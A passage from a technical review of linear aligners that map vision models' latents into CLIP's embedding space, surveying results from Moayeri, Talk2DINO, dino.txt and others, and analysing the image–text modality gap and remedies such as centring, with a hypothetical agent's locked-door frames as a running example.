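The choice of objective had a clearer effect. Instead of training the aligner to predict CLIP's image embeddings, the group also tried training it directly as an ImageNet classifier, with the text embeddings of the class names as fixed weights. This raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points on tests related to ImageNet and lowered it by about 11 on unrelated ones, such as textures, hair colour and house numbers. Their explanation is that the map can discard anything irrelevant to the chosen classes. This is the loss of information described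 in the previous section, observed here in real networks.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest two further objectives for cases where faithfulness to the source model matters most. One replaces the labels with the source model's own predictions. The other uses no images and fits the map so that the map followed by a fixed classifier in CLIP's space equals the source model's classifier. For an agent, the counterpart of the first objective would be to fit the map to preserve the agent's choice of action.

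### Queries in words

The strongest evidence that words work as queries comes from zero-shot classification, where the classifier gets no labelled examples and picks the category whose name has the highest concept score. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 17 broad groups of living things, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. Self-supervised transformers reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. The models also did well on other image collections, including small pixelated pictures and photographs of clothing, and in a few cases they beat the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the concept vectors.

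The self-supervised result is the most informative of these because the model was trained without labels. A supervised ImageNet classifier has already learned to separate individual lizard species, so it only has to combine several known classes to recognise a lizard. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that models learn far more than they are taught, and that they organise their latents so that many concepts are roughly linearly separable.

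The 85% result shows that a linear map can recover these distinctions from the latents, but not that the source model would have grouped the animals this way without CLIP. The aligner learned from 1.28 million CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers each, about 655 million target values, and these embeddings already reflect CLIP's categories. "Zero-shot" is accurate in that the aligner was given no animal labels, but CLIP's embeddings served as a kind of label. The test images also came from ImageNet, like those used for fitting, and the categories were broad.

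Performance on simpler visual properties was uneven. Most models were only slightly better than chance at reading digits. An adversarially trained ResNet was roughly twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may never have learned to distinguish the digits, since doing so is of little use for ImageNet. The results directly show only that the digits couldn't be reliably told apart using words after the latents were mapped into CLIP's space. A supervised probe on the same latents would help show whether the models had learned the distinction.

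The models recognised textures and shapes far better than chance, and most of them outperformed CLIP on colours. But the colour test had only 11 images, each a uniform patch of one colour, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. In a test on photographs, described below, colours were the least reliable attributes. The patch results are therefore not good evidence that an aligner can tell a yellow key from a blue one.

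Concept scores can also summarise whole collections. ObjectNet is a set of photographs taken in people's homes, on which ImageNet classifiers often fail. With a ResNet-50 as the source model, scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This kind of comparison only requires the average score to be accurate, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy on each image.

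### Attributes and decoded words

RIVAL10 is a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with labels for 28 attributes such as colours and body parts. Moayeri and colleagues used it to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. They mapped the latents of a ResNet-50 into CLIP's space, computed 28 concept scores for each image, and trained a linear layer to predict the class from them. They did not use the attribute labels in training.

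The model reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier that used the true attribute labels. To check the attribute scores, the group computed each attribute's AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. The average was 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and 72% of attributes reached at least 0.75. Scores for parts of objects were the most reliable, and some were nearly perfect.

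The 93.8% figure is weaker evidence about the concepts than it looks, because the final layer can use any information in the 28 scores that separates the classes, whether or not the scores match their names. In one error, the model classified a truck as a ship, and the score for "blue" contributed most to the difference, perhaps because ships often appear against water and sky. The AUROC values directly measure how well each score matches its name. At an AUROC of 0.8, a random image with the attribute scores below a random image without it 20% of the time.

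Moayeri and colleagues also tried the reverse, turning vectors into words. The final layer of an ImageNet classifier scores each class by multiplying the latent with that class's weight vector. They rescaled these weight vectors to the typical size of image latents, mapped them into CLIP's space and used the ZeroCap decoder to produce one word for each. Two annotators then compared every word with a collage of images from the class. The table gives the percentage of judgements in each category.

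| Source model | Word relevant to the images | Describes the main object or a similar one | Describes the main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.5 | 84.6 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1 | 88.4 | 71.4 |
| Self-supervised transformer (DINO) | 92.2 | 76.5 | 60.5 |

The figure of over 92% comes from the first column, which is a generous standard because it counts words for other things that often appear in the pictures, such as "freeway" for the class of water towers. About a tenth of the words were of this kind, and Moayeri and colleagues propose using them to find misleading associations in a classifier. The stricter figure averages 67%. The annotators agreed on whether a word was related to the images in 89% of cases, but on the exact category in only 54%, so the last column is the least certain. Many words that missed the exact class were close in meaning, such as "python" for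 a boa constrictor and "clock" for an hourglass.

### Maps trained on captions

Moayeri and colleagues trained their aligners only on images. Other researchers train the connection between a vision model and text on image-caption pairs, and their results give some idea of what captions and nonlinear maps add.

Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, left both CLIP and DINOv2 frozen. DINOv2 is a self-supervised transformer whose patch vectors locate objects well. Their method, Talk2DINO, moves the phrase instead of the latent, carrying a CLIP text embedding t into DINOv2's space with two affine layers and a hyperbolic tangent between them:

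ψ(t) = W₂ tanh(W₁t + b₁) + b₂

For the base-sized model, this comes to about a million parameters. Training used about 80,000 captioned images from the COCO dataset and a contrastive objective like CLIP's. Each attention head in DINOv2's last layer highlights a different region of the image. For each caption, the method uses the region that matches it best, so that "a dog on a sofa" isn't compared with the whole room.

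Barsellotti and colleagues tested Talk2DINO on segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to a named category. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. On the Pascal VOC images with 20 categories, Talk2DINO scored 87.1 with its two-layer map and 85.1 with a linear map instead. On four other collections, the linear map scored 1 to 2 points lower than the two-layer map.

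Barsellotti and colleagues take the small loss to mean that an affine map can produce DINOv2's space from CLIP's without losing much information, but the test can't support so strong a claim. Segmentation only requires the text vector for "dog" to be closer to patches showing dogs than the other categories' vectors are. The map doesn't have to reproduce DINOv2's latents, and Talk2DINO maps only text embeddings. The result does show that a phrase mapped into the source model's space can still work as a query. Moayeri and colleagues, who found the reverse map less effective, trained it without text.

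*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) takes a more compute-intensive approach, training a new text encoder from scratch. Its method, dino.txt, keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains the text encoder to place each caption near its image. A full run covers about 3.2 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. The simplest version has no learned map on the image side. A phrase's score is then the dot product of its text vector and the frozen latent, divided by their lengths. Apart from that division, the score is linear in the latent, however complex the text encoder is.

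This linear reading reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet with no labelled examples. Jose and colleagues then added two trainable transformer blocks on top of DINOv2. These blocks can combine information from different patches nonlinearly. They did not change ImageNet accuracy but improved retrieval, the task of finding the image that matches a given caption.

| Method and test | Linear reading | With nonlinear layers |
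|---|---|---|
| Barsellotti and colleagues, segmentation on Pascal VOC | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| Barsellotti and colleagues, segmentation on ADE20K | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Jose and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Jose and colleagues, caption-to-image retrieval on COCO (%) | 35.1 | 42.1 |
| Jose and colleagues, segmentation on ADE20K | 18.2 | 20.4 |

So nonlinearity adds almost nothing for naming an object's category, a little for segmentation and a good deal for retrieval. Retrieval is probably the closest to what one would want from an agent's latent, because captions mention the state and arrangement of objects as well as their categories. An affine aligner that does well on categories may therefore still miss these details. But the improvement doesn't show that a nonlinear aligner would be better for interpretation, because the added blocks can compute features that no single vector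 in the frozen model represents. The aligner's output would then partly reflect the blocks' computation.

The results also depend on which of the encoder's vectors is used. Vision transformers usually summarise an image in one vector, the class token. When Jose and colleagues appended the average of the patch vectors to it, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 79.2%, but retrieval rose from 30.2% to 34.7% and segmentation on ADE20K from 8.3 to 18.2. The frozen network's patch vectors therefore contained some detail that the class token lacked.

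### Which source models fit poorly

Captioned data can also be used to compare source models under one procedure. Jose and colleagues trained text encoders for four frozen vision models. ImageNet accuracy was 78.8% for DINOv2, 71.3% for its predecessor DINO, 67.7% for I-JEPA and 52.3% for MAE. I-JEPA learns by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of an image, and MAE learns by reconstructing missing pixels. Retrieval scores followed the same order, falling from 30.2% to 13.6%. The models differed in size, training data and objective, so the objective alone does not explain the differences in scores.

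Barsellotti and colleagues found much larger differences. With base-sized models on Pascal VOC, their method scored 87.1 with DINOv2, 27.3 with DINO and 9.5 with MAE. CLIP's own image encoder scored 55.4, although it was trained with the same text encoder. The ranking reflects the method's dependence on clean patch vectors and attention heads, so it is weak evidence about whole-image embeddings. DINOv2's score fell to 74.2 without registers, which are extra tokens that remove artefacts from its attention maps.

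MAE came last in both studies. This may matter for agents because some of their latents, such as DreamerV3's, are also trained partly to reconstruct their input. A latent can contain everything needed to reconstruct a scene but encode the scene's categories in a form that a linear map cannot read. Whether this happens in an agent has to be measured, since DreamerV3's latent must also predict reward, and the frames it encodes are much simpler than photographs.

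### Newer encoders

More recent vision models connect to text more strongly. *DINOv3* (2025) applies the dino.txt recipe to a large DINOv3 model and reports 82.3% on ImageNet, slightly behind the 83.1% of SigLIP 2, a text-image model trained on pairs from the start. On ADE20K segmentation, DINOv3 scores 24.7 and SigLIP 2 scores 10.8. These results use a trained text encoder, so they do not give the R² of an affine map from DINOv3 to CLIP.

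*A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) trains affine maps (linear aligners) from several image classifiers into both CLIP and SigLIP, and describes the fit as consistently high for both. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions and SigLIP's have 768, so the method isn't tied to one text-image space. For small networks such as ResNet18, running the classifier and the aligner is faster than running CLIP or SigLIP.

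*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It uses DINOv2 to improve CLIP's image encoder, and tests a linear projector from DINOv2 into CLIP's space as a baseline. The projector brought limited improvements or significant drops in zero-shot accuracy, while the paper's own method gained about 1 percentage point. This doesn't contradict Moayeri and colleagues, because improving on CLIP is a harder test than retaining most of its accuracy. But it suggests that a linear map doesn't automatically carry over what DINOv2 encodes better than CLIP.

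*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict the variables underlying its test images from an encoder's features, then runs the regression in reverse. For DINOv3, the features explained 39% of the variance in the variables, but the variables explained only 17% of the variance in the features. For CLIP, the figures were 41% and 19%. A target can thus be fairly predictable from a latent while accounting for little of what the latent contains. Similarly, an aligner's R² measures how much of CLIP's embedding it predicts, but not how much of the source model's representation that embedding captures.

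The paper also trained probes on one visual style and tested them on another. The DINOv3 probe's predictions still correlated with the correct values, at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other, compared with 0.10 or less for an untrained network. But R² fell to −58.8 because the features had a different scale in the new style. An aligner fitted on photographs and applied to game frames could fail in the same way, with a very low R² but concept scores that still rank some images correctly, so it would be sensible to report both R² and a measure of correlation or ranking.

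Published fits for video models such as V-JEPA 2, which would be closer to an agent's world model, are hard to find.

### How much paired data a text connection needs

An aligner into CLIP can be trained without new captions. They are needed to connect a vision model to a text encoder that has never learned from images. Talk2DINO uses 80,000 captioned images, but fewer can be enough. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) trains light projection layers between frozen DINOv2 models and frozen language models with limited pairs, and *SOTAlign* (2026) supplements a small paired set with unpaired images and texts.

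*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses no image-text pairs. The usual approach alternates between matching a batch of images to a batch of texts as well as the current map allows and refitting an orthogonal map to those matches. This search can settle on a wrong matching that scores well on its own objective. Yin and colleagues make it more reliable by combining several encoders of each kind. All the vision encoders process the same images, so their vectors can be joined and reduced to one shared space of 768 dimensions. The text encoders are combined in the same way, and the search then looks for a single orthogonal map between the two shared spaces. Each encoder also gets its own map into its shared space, and multiplying the three matrices gives a linear map for any pair of encoders.

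The experiments paired seven configurations of vision encoders, including the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, with three text encoders, using five random seeds. Fitting used about 41,000 images and 41,000 captions of other images. Error is the fraction of texts that score higher than an image's true caption. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and anything above 0.05 counts as a failure. Fitting each pair separately failed in 68 of 105 cases, with an average error of 0.146. The combined method never failed, and its average error was 0.010. On one difficult pair of encoders, the combined method without any captioned images had an error of 0.020, slightly lower than the 0.023 from the separate fit with 1,000 captioned images.

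These maps are still coarse. An error of 0.010 means that about 400 of the 40,504 captions in the COCO validation set rank ahead of the right one. Average zero-shot accuracy on ten classification tests, run without DINOv3, rose from 10.9% to 19.6%, still far below that of models trained on pairs. Recognition of aircraft models and traffic signs remained weak even when the group fitted orthogonal maps on true pairs, so the lack of captions was not the only obstacle for these categories.

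*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a better match without pairs. Its text encoder learns from text alone by predicting embeddings and is then aligned with frozen image encoders. Its results did not differ significantly from those of CLIP's text encoder on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes, but it did worse than CLIP's on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

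## Measurements of the gap between image and text embeddings

An aligner learns from image embeddings, but its users query it with text embeddings. This would be harmless if CLIP mixed the two in one region of its space, and it does not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, scaled every vector to length 1, and averaged the images and the captions separately. The modality gap is the distance between the two averages, or centroids:

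gap = ‖m − μ‖

Here m is the average image embedding (ū in the earlier formulas) and μ is the average text embedding. For CLIP the gap was 0.82, out of a maximum of 2. The measurements in this section describe the space into which an aligner would map an agent's latents, but none of them involve an agent.

The distance between centroids is a crude measure because it ignores both how widely each set of embeddings spreads and whether matching pairs are close together, as *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) argues. The paper instead compares the distance between matching pairs with typical distances within each modality. A third measure is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings, where 50% means no gap. These measures can disagree sharply, as an experiment below shows.

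### Why the gap exists

Liang and colleagues trace the gap first to the encoders' state before training. Deep networks tend to output vectors in a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of two different pictures was 0.56 for a trained ResNet and 0.99 for one with random weights. The nonlinear layers seem to cause this, since networks with only linear layers showed little of it. When the group initialised one network 25 times, each version produced a distinct cone from the same data. A text-image model has two encoders, so its image and text embeddings start out in different cones.

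Training then does not bring the image and text embeddings together. CLIP divides each cosine by a learned number, the temperature, before converting the cosines into probabilities. The temperature ends at 0.01, so a caption whose cosine is 0.01 higher gets about 2.7 times the probability. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's two sets of embeddings towards each other and recalculated the training loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, a smaller gap gave a lower loss.

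They also trained two small models from scratch. The first started with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. Before training the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 during training. The starting position therefore matters, but the second model still developed a gap more than half as large as the first model's.

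Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images, and shifted one set of embeddings to remove any initial gap. They trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could then tell the two encoders' outputs apart perfectly. However, the centroids were only 0.06 apart, less than a tenth of the distance in CLIP, so the experiment explains the separation better than it explains the size of CLIP's gap.

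Schrodi and colleagues attribute most of the gap to unequal information. A caption leaves out most of what its image shows, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption will mention. They repeated the test with two image encoders, and the gap was 0.058. When the second encoder received a randomly cropped copy half the time, the gap rose to 0.265. In another experiment, they used images of digits that varied in five attributes, such as colour and thickness, and changed only how many of these the captions mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more attributes. Cutting real captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

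Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) give the most recent explanation in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders the same initial weights and trained them on differently altered copies of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the centroids of the two encoders' outputs ended 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier separated the outputs perfectly. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier did little better than guessing.

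Their analysis shows why a low temperature has this effect. Let aᵢⱼ be the cosine between image i and text j. If some other text scores higher than the image's own caption, the loss for that image at a low temperature is approximately

(maxⱼ aᵢⱼ − aᵢᵢ) / τ

where τ is the temperature. Suppose the correct caption scores 0.70, the best wrong one scores 0.75, and τ is 0.01. The loss is then about 5. If all of the image's cosines move halfway towards their average, the difference shrinks to 0.025 and the loss to about 2.5, although the order of the captions hasn't changed. Training can therefore reduce the loss by gathering the texts into a tight cluster at some distance from the images.

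These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements between the papers suggest. Mager and colleagues' analysis assumes that the encoders cannot rank some pairs correctly, and incomplete captions are an obvious source of such pairs. In a simulation by Liang and colleagues, removing the mismatched pairs eliminated the force that kept images and texts apart. Initialisation looks like the least important cause, since Schrodi and colleagues' models closed a large initial gap when the captions named every attribute.

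### How the gap affects a query

CLIP can classify images despite the gap because much of the gap does not affect how concepts compare. To simplify, we can score several concept vectors t against one image embedding u using plain dot products. Shifting the whole text region by a vector s then changes every score by the same amount, u·s, so the ranking of concepts for that image stays the same.

The position of the image region does matter. Write each image embedding as u = m + ũ, where ũ is what distinguishes the image from the average, and each concept vector as t = μ + t̃, where μ now stands for the average concept vector. The dot product then has four parts:

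u·t = m·μ + ũ·μ + m·t̃ + ũ·t̃

The first part is the same for every image and concept. The second depends only on the image, so it can distort a ranking of images for one concept but not a ranking of concepts for one image. The third depends only on the concept, so it can distort a ranking of concepts for one image but not a ranking of images for one concept. Only the fourth reflects how well a particular image fits a particular concept.

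When someone ranks concepts for one image, the score of each concept t therefore includes a bias m·t, its score for the average image. Suppose an agent faces a locked door. The bias is 0.20 and the image-specific part ũ·t is 0.05 for "a locked door", compared with 0.26 and 0.01 for "an open door".

| Concept | Bias m·t | Image-specific part ũ·t | Raw score | Score after subtracting m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
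| "a locked door" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "an open door" | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The wrong concept wins on raw scores. Subtracting the average image embedding before taking the dot products removes the bias and reverses the order.

An aligner makes this problem worse, because mapped latents lie closer to the average image than CLIP's own embeddings do. A mapped latent has the full bias, but if R² is 0.6 in every direction, it retains on average only 60% of the true image-specific part. Suppose the biases were closer, at 0.20 for the locked door and 0.23 for the open one. If CLIP's own embedding gave scores of 0.25 and 0.24, correctly ranking the locked door first, the mapped latent would give about 0.230 and 0.236, reversing the order. If the latent contained no useful information, the concept with the largest bias would score highest on every frame.

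There is a way to avoid the bias without estimating any averages. One can take the difference between the scores for "a locked door" and "an open door", and see how it changes when the agent unlocks the door. This change equals

(u₂ − u₁)·(t₁ − t₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the embeddings before and after, and t₁ and t₂ are the two concept vectors. Both averages cancel, and so does the aligner's offset b. Comparing two phrases on one frame would leave the concept bias, and comparing one phrase across two frames would leave the part that depends only on the image. The test needs two frames that differ in little except the lock, which a simulator can supply.

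### What normalisation changes

Each concept score is a cosine, which is the dot product of the image and text vectors divided by their lengths. Dividing by the image vector's length doesn't change the order of concepts for that image, but dividing by the text vectors' lengths can, because adding the same vector to all the text vectors changes some of their lengths more than others.

For example, the image vector (1, 0) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with the concept vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.87), which have length 1 to within rounding. Adding (0, 0.87) to both concept vectors leaves their dot products with the image vector unchanged, but the cosines become about 0.34 and 1, so the order of the two concepts reverses.

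With real embeddings the effect is usually much smaller. Schrodi and colleagues tested it with CLIP and SigLIP on two image collections labelled with objects and their attributes. For each attribute, they averaged the text embeddings over all objects, much as one builds a concept vector, subtracted the overall text average, and moved the resulting vector to the image side of the gap. Across eight comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 0.24 percentage points. The derivation predicts this for a shift common to all the texts, with the small changes due to normalisation.

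The same shift raised the average cosine between corresponding text and image concepts from 0.39 to 0.86 for CLIP on one collection. Schrodi and colleagues interpret this as good alignment once the gap is corrected. Much of the increase probably comes from the average image vector, which the shifted text concepts and the image concepts now share. A higher cosine is therefore weak evidence that a correction has improved the match between words and images.

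Normalising after centring can also amplify noise. A generic phrase such as "a picture of something" lies close to the text average, so subtracting that average leaves a short vector, and dividing by its length magnifies everything in it, including noise. It would be safer to compare dot products as well as cosines, and to be suspicious of a high score for a phrase whose centred vector is very short.

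### Collections of similar images

The effect of the bias depends on how similar the images are. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports the length of the average embedding, ‖m‖, for several collections. If every embedding has length 1, the average squared length of the image-specific part is 1 − ‖m‖². The last column below applies this formula to the paper's figures for CLIP.

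| Image collection | Length of average embedding | Share of squared length that varies between images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA, everyday photographs | 0.691 | 52% |
| Recipes5k, food | 0.810 | 34% |
| DAQUAR, indoor scenes | 0.862 | 26% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 0.920 | 15% |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 0.970 | 6% |
| BRSET, retinal photographs | 0.986 | 3% |

The chest X-rays share almost all of their embedding with the rest of their collection. Frames from a single grid world are probably more like the X-rays than the everyday photographs in this respect. If so, a concept's score on these frames would consist largely of the concept's bias, and a difference of 0.01 between frames could be meaningful even if all the scores looked nearly equal.

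Training on the domain can spread the image embeddings out. MedSigLIP, a medical relative of SigLIP, had average lengths of 0.735 on the X-rays and 0.731 on the retinal photographs, compared with 0.974 and 0.980 for SigLIP. However, MedSigLIP's text embeddings for the skin-lesion data were more concentrated than SigLIP's. Restrepo and colleagues also report smaller gaps in the two medical models than in the two general ones. These results suggest that fine-tuning a text-image model on captioned game frames could make finer distinctions visible, but the aligner would then have a new target embedding space, and its text embeddings would need testing.

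### Directions that belong to one modality

The gap is concentrated in a few directions. Schrodi and colleagues compared the average of each embedding coordinate over images with its average over texts. The two averages were similar for most coordinates but very different for a few, and two coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. These coordinates varied a lot in one modality and hardly at all in the other.

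A coordinate that varies only among images or only among texts cannot help match an image to a phrase. In the first case, it adds nearly the same amount to every concept's score for a given image. In the second, it gives each concept a fixed advantage or disadvantage on every image, which is a concentrated form of the concept bias.

Predicting image-only coordinates well raises an aligner's R², even though no phrase can distinguish images by them. An aligner could therefore reach an R² of 0.6 partly by predicting variation that text queries cannot use. R² computed on the concept scores (t·u for each phrase in the concept list) would be a more relevant measure.

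Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates that differ between image and text embeddings to zero one after another, starting with those that differed most. The gap closed gradually, but performance fell sharply and only partly recovered. Some of these coordinates are so large that removing them and rescaling the vectors changes which texts are nearest to which images.

Unequal information in images and captions also affects which concepts get large directions. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the 98 text-image models they studied respond more strongly to objects than to attributes. This is because a caption is likely to name the main object in its image but usually omits most of that object's attributes. Attribute words are still more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large training set. When the researchers trained small models on captions that always named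 some other factor, such as colour, the models became biased towards that factor.

Captions seldom mention details like the lock on a door, so CLIP probably represents them weakly, and an aligner could easily lose them. CLIP recognizes attributes poorly even in photographs. On MIT-States, a collection of images of objects in various conditions, it picked the right adjective out of 115 for 19% of images and the right object out of 245 for 45%. Some of the adjectives counted as wrong may be correct, since several can suit one image.

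### Centring and linear realignment

The simplest remedy is to subtract m from the image embeddings and μ from the concept vectors. Both centroids are then zero, so the gap as Liang and colleagues define it disappears, and plain dot products contain only the image-specific match ũ·t̃. For an aligner, subtracting the average mapped latent has the same effect as subtracting m.

The average has to come from the same kind of images as those being scored. If m is the average over ImageNet but the queries concern game frames, the scores keep a bias equal to the dot product of t with the difference between the ImageNet and game-frame averages. The average should also be computed from varied frames, because centred scores can't show what all the frames have in common. If every frame contains a door, the average score for "a door" becomes zero, however clearly the source model represents doors.

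Centring may also remove useful information. The ideal contrastive score, described earlier, depends on how much more often an image and a text occur together than chance predicts. Averaged over all images, this score is lower for a specific phrase than for a generic one, because a specific phrase fits few images. Part of the concept bias is therefore useful, and subtracting it raises the scores of specific phrases relative to generic ones. This matters less when the concepts are equally specific, such as "a locked door" and "an open door". It also matters less when the frames are unlike anything in CLIP's training data, because there is then no particular reason to expect the learned bias to be correct.

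Closing the gap by a shift differs from centring. Liang and colleagues, and later Restrepo and colleagues, moved images and texts towards each other along the line between the centroids. When the gap is fully closed, both centroids lie at the midpoint (m + μ)/2, which is generally not zero. The concept bias is then ((m + μ)/2)·t̃, so it changes but does not disappear. Experiments with such shifts therefore provide little evidence about how well centring works.

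A stronger remedy is to fit a linear regression from CLIP's caption embeddings to the matching image embeddings, using the same closed-form solution as for an aligner, and apply the resulting matrix A to every concept vector. Unlike a shift, this can change how concepts rank for an image, because it gives some directions more weight than others. A version restricted to rotations and reflections nearly closed the initial gap in Liang and colleagues' untrained model, but that result does not show whether such a map would improve queries to a trained model.

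There is some reason to doubt that a rotation would align the image and text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings of each class in several datasets, did the same for the embeddings of the class names, and compared the order of each class's neighbours in images and in text. Their measure is 0 for identical orders, 1 for reversed orders, and 0.5 on average for unrelated ones. CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet. A rotation can't fix this mismatch, because it doesn't change the order of each class's neighbours. The result is surprisingly bad, since one would expect similar animals to be neighbours in both images and text, and it is worth checking with another measure.

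A less restricted map could rearrange the text embeddings, but training it would require captions that cover the distinctions of interest. For a grid world, one could generate these captions from the simulator's state. But if most captions paired dungeons with locked doors, the map could learn that correlation, as an aligner can.

### Spectral methods and optimal transport

Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, tested two more elaborate methods for closing the gap. The spectral method builds a graph with edges only between images and texts, weighted by their similarity, and computes a new position for every item from the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from this graph. Optimal transport looks for a way to move the image embeddings onto the text embeddings with the least total movement, while keeping similar items together.

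Their main test put 2,500 images and their 2,500 captions in one pool. They used an image as the query and checked whether its caption was among the 20 closest items.

| Model, COCO pairs | Original embeddings | Optimal transport | Spectral, 120 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 26% | 71% |
| SigLIP | 0% | 18% | 81% |
| LLM2CLIP | 8% | 46% | 87% |

The zeros occur because the pool contained images as well as captions. With CLIP, the highest-ranked caption had an average rank of 2,474, behind nearly all the images. Ranking a concept list for one latent compares only texts, so these figures do not measure the benefit for an aligner.

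The spectral method also has a practical drawback, because it gives positions only to the items in its graph. Placing a new frame or phrase requires adding it and recalculating, or using some extension of the method. Even if this worked well, the result would no longer be an affine function of the latent, so the reasons for trusting a simple map would apply only to the first stage. Mean-centring has neither problem and seems the better first choice.

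### Whether a smaller gap improves results

Studies of the gap disagree about whether closing it helps. Liang and colleagues found that a larger gap raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8%, while a smaller one raised its accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5%. The higher accuracies are the best over a range of gap sizes, so some improvement was likely whichever direction was better. On face photographs, increasing the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 slightly reduced the rate of offensive labels in every group where the rate changed.

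Comparisons between trained models do not clearly show whether a smaller gap is associated with better performance. Among the 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues studied, those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but model size and the amount of training data were more strongly associated with performance. Within groups trained on the same dataset, models with a smaller gap by their own measure performed better in seven of ten comparisons. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, as the groups had only 7 to 20 models.

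Retraining gives more control over the gap. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with extra loss terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings out. With 128-dimensional embeddings, this reduced the gap from 0.66 to between 0.08 and 0.14, depending on the terms. Average accuracy over five classification datasets rose from about 35% to 37%, but the models did not get better at finding the right caption for an image. The models were weak to begin with, at 13% accuracy on ImageNet, because the group had replaced CLIP's final projection with a new, smaller one.

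Mager and colleagues tested a similar loss on a version of CLIP with its original dimensions, along with two other ways to close the gap. One raises the temperature to 0.7. The other, which they developed, swaps the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch. The loss then compares some images with other images, so pushing all images away from all texts no longer reduces it. All the models in the table were trained further on COCO.

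| Fine-tuning method | Gap | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Correct caption ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 51.9 | 75.8 |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 54.0 | 75.8 |
| Half of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 46.3 | 75.2 |
| Extra terms as in Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 43.6 | 76.3 |
| High temperature | 0.02 | 15.5 | 49.7 |

Two of these models have the same gap of 0.12 but differ by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet, and the model with the smallest gap performs by far the worst. The size of the gap evidently does not determine how well text queries work, and the way training closes it matters more. The swapping method improved accuracy on all four classification sets when it affected 1% of pairs, but its advantage shrank or disappeared at higher rates.

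Restrepo and colleagues are more positive about closing the gap, at least partly. They kept the encoders frozen, moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, concatenated the two vectors for each case, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Moderate shifts improved performance across their datasets, although closing the gap fully sometimes did slightly worse. A linear classifier with an intercept can absorb any constant shift of its inputs, so the improvement must come from rescaling the vectors after the shift or from easier training. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples and given the text for each case, so the test doesn't resemble scoring an image against a list of phrases.

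The size of the text encoder can matter as much as the gap. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders on each of two caption datasets. For most image encoders, accuracy with text queries rose with the size of the text encoder, peaked and then fell. A standard pair, with a text encoder of 63 million parameters and an image encoder of 86 million, averaged 37.7% accuracy over 30 tasks. Reducing the text encoder to 18 million parameters raised the average to 38.1%.

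Larger text encoders spread the embeddings more evenly but left matching images and texts further apart. Char and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, and found that stronger regularisation of the text encoder alone reversed it. They trained on at most about 12 million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million. Their biggest image encoder showed no decline when trained on the larger of their datasets, so the optimum for a model of CLIP's scale could be quite different.

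Larger text encoders did not reduce the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings. The image embeddings kept their information, but their match with the text embeddings got worse. Anyone choosing a text-image model as the target for an aligner should therefore test it with phrases, because a linear probe on the image embeddings doesn't measure how well they match text.

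## Experiments with concept lists fixed in advance

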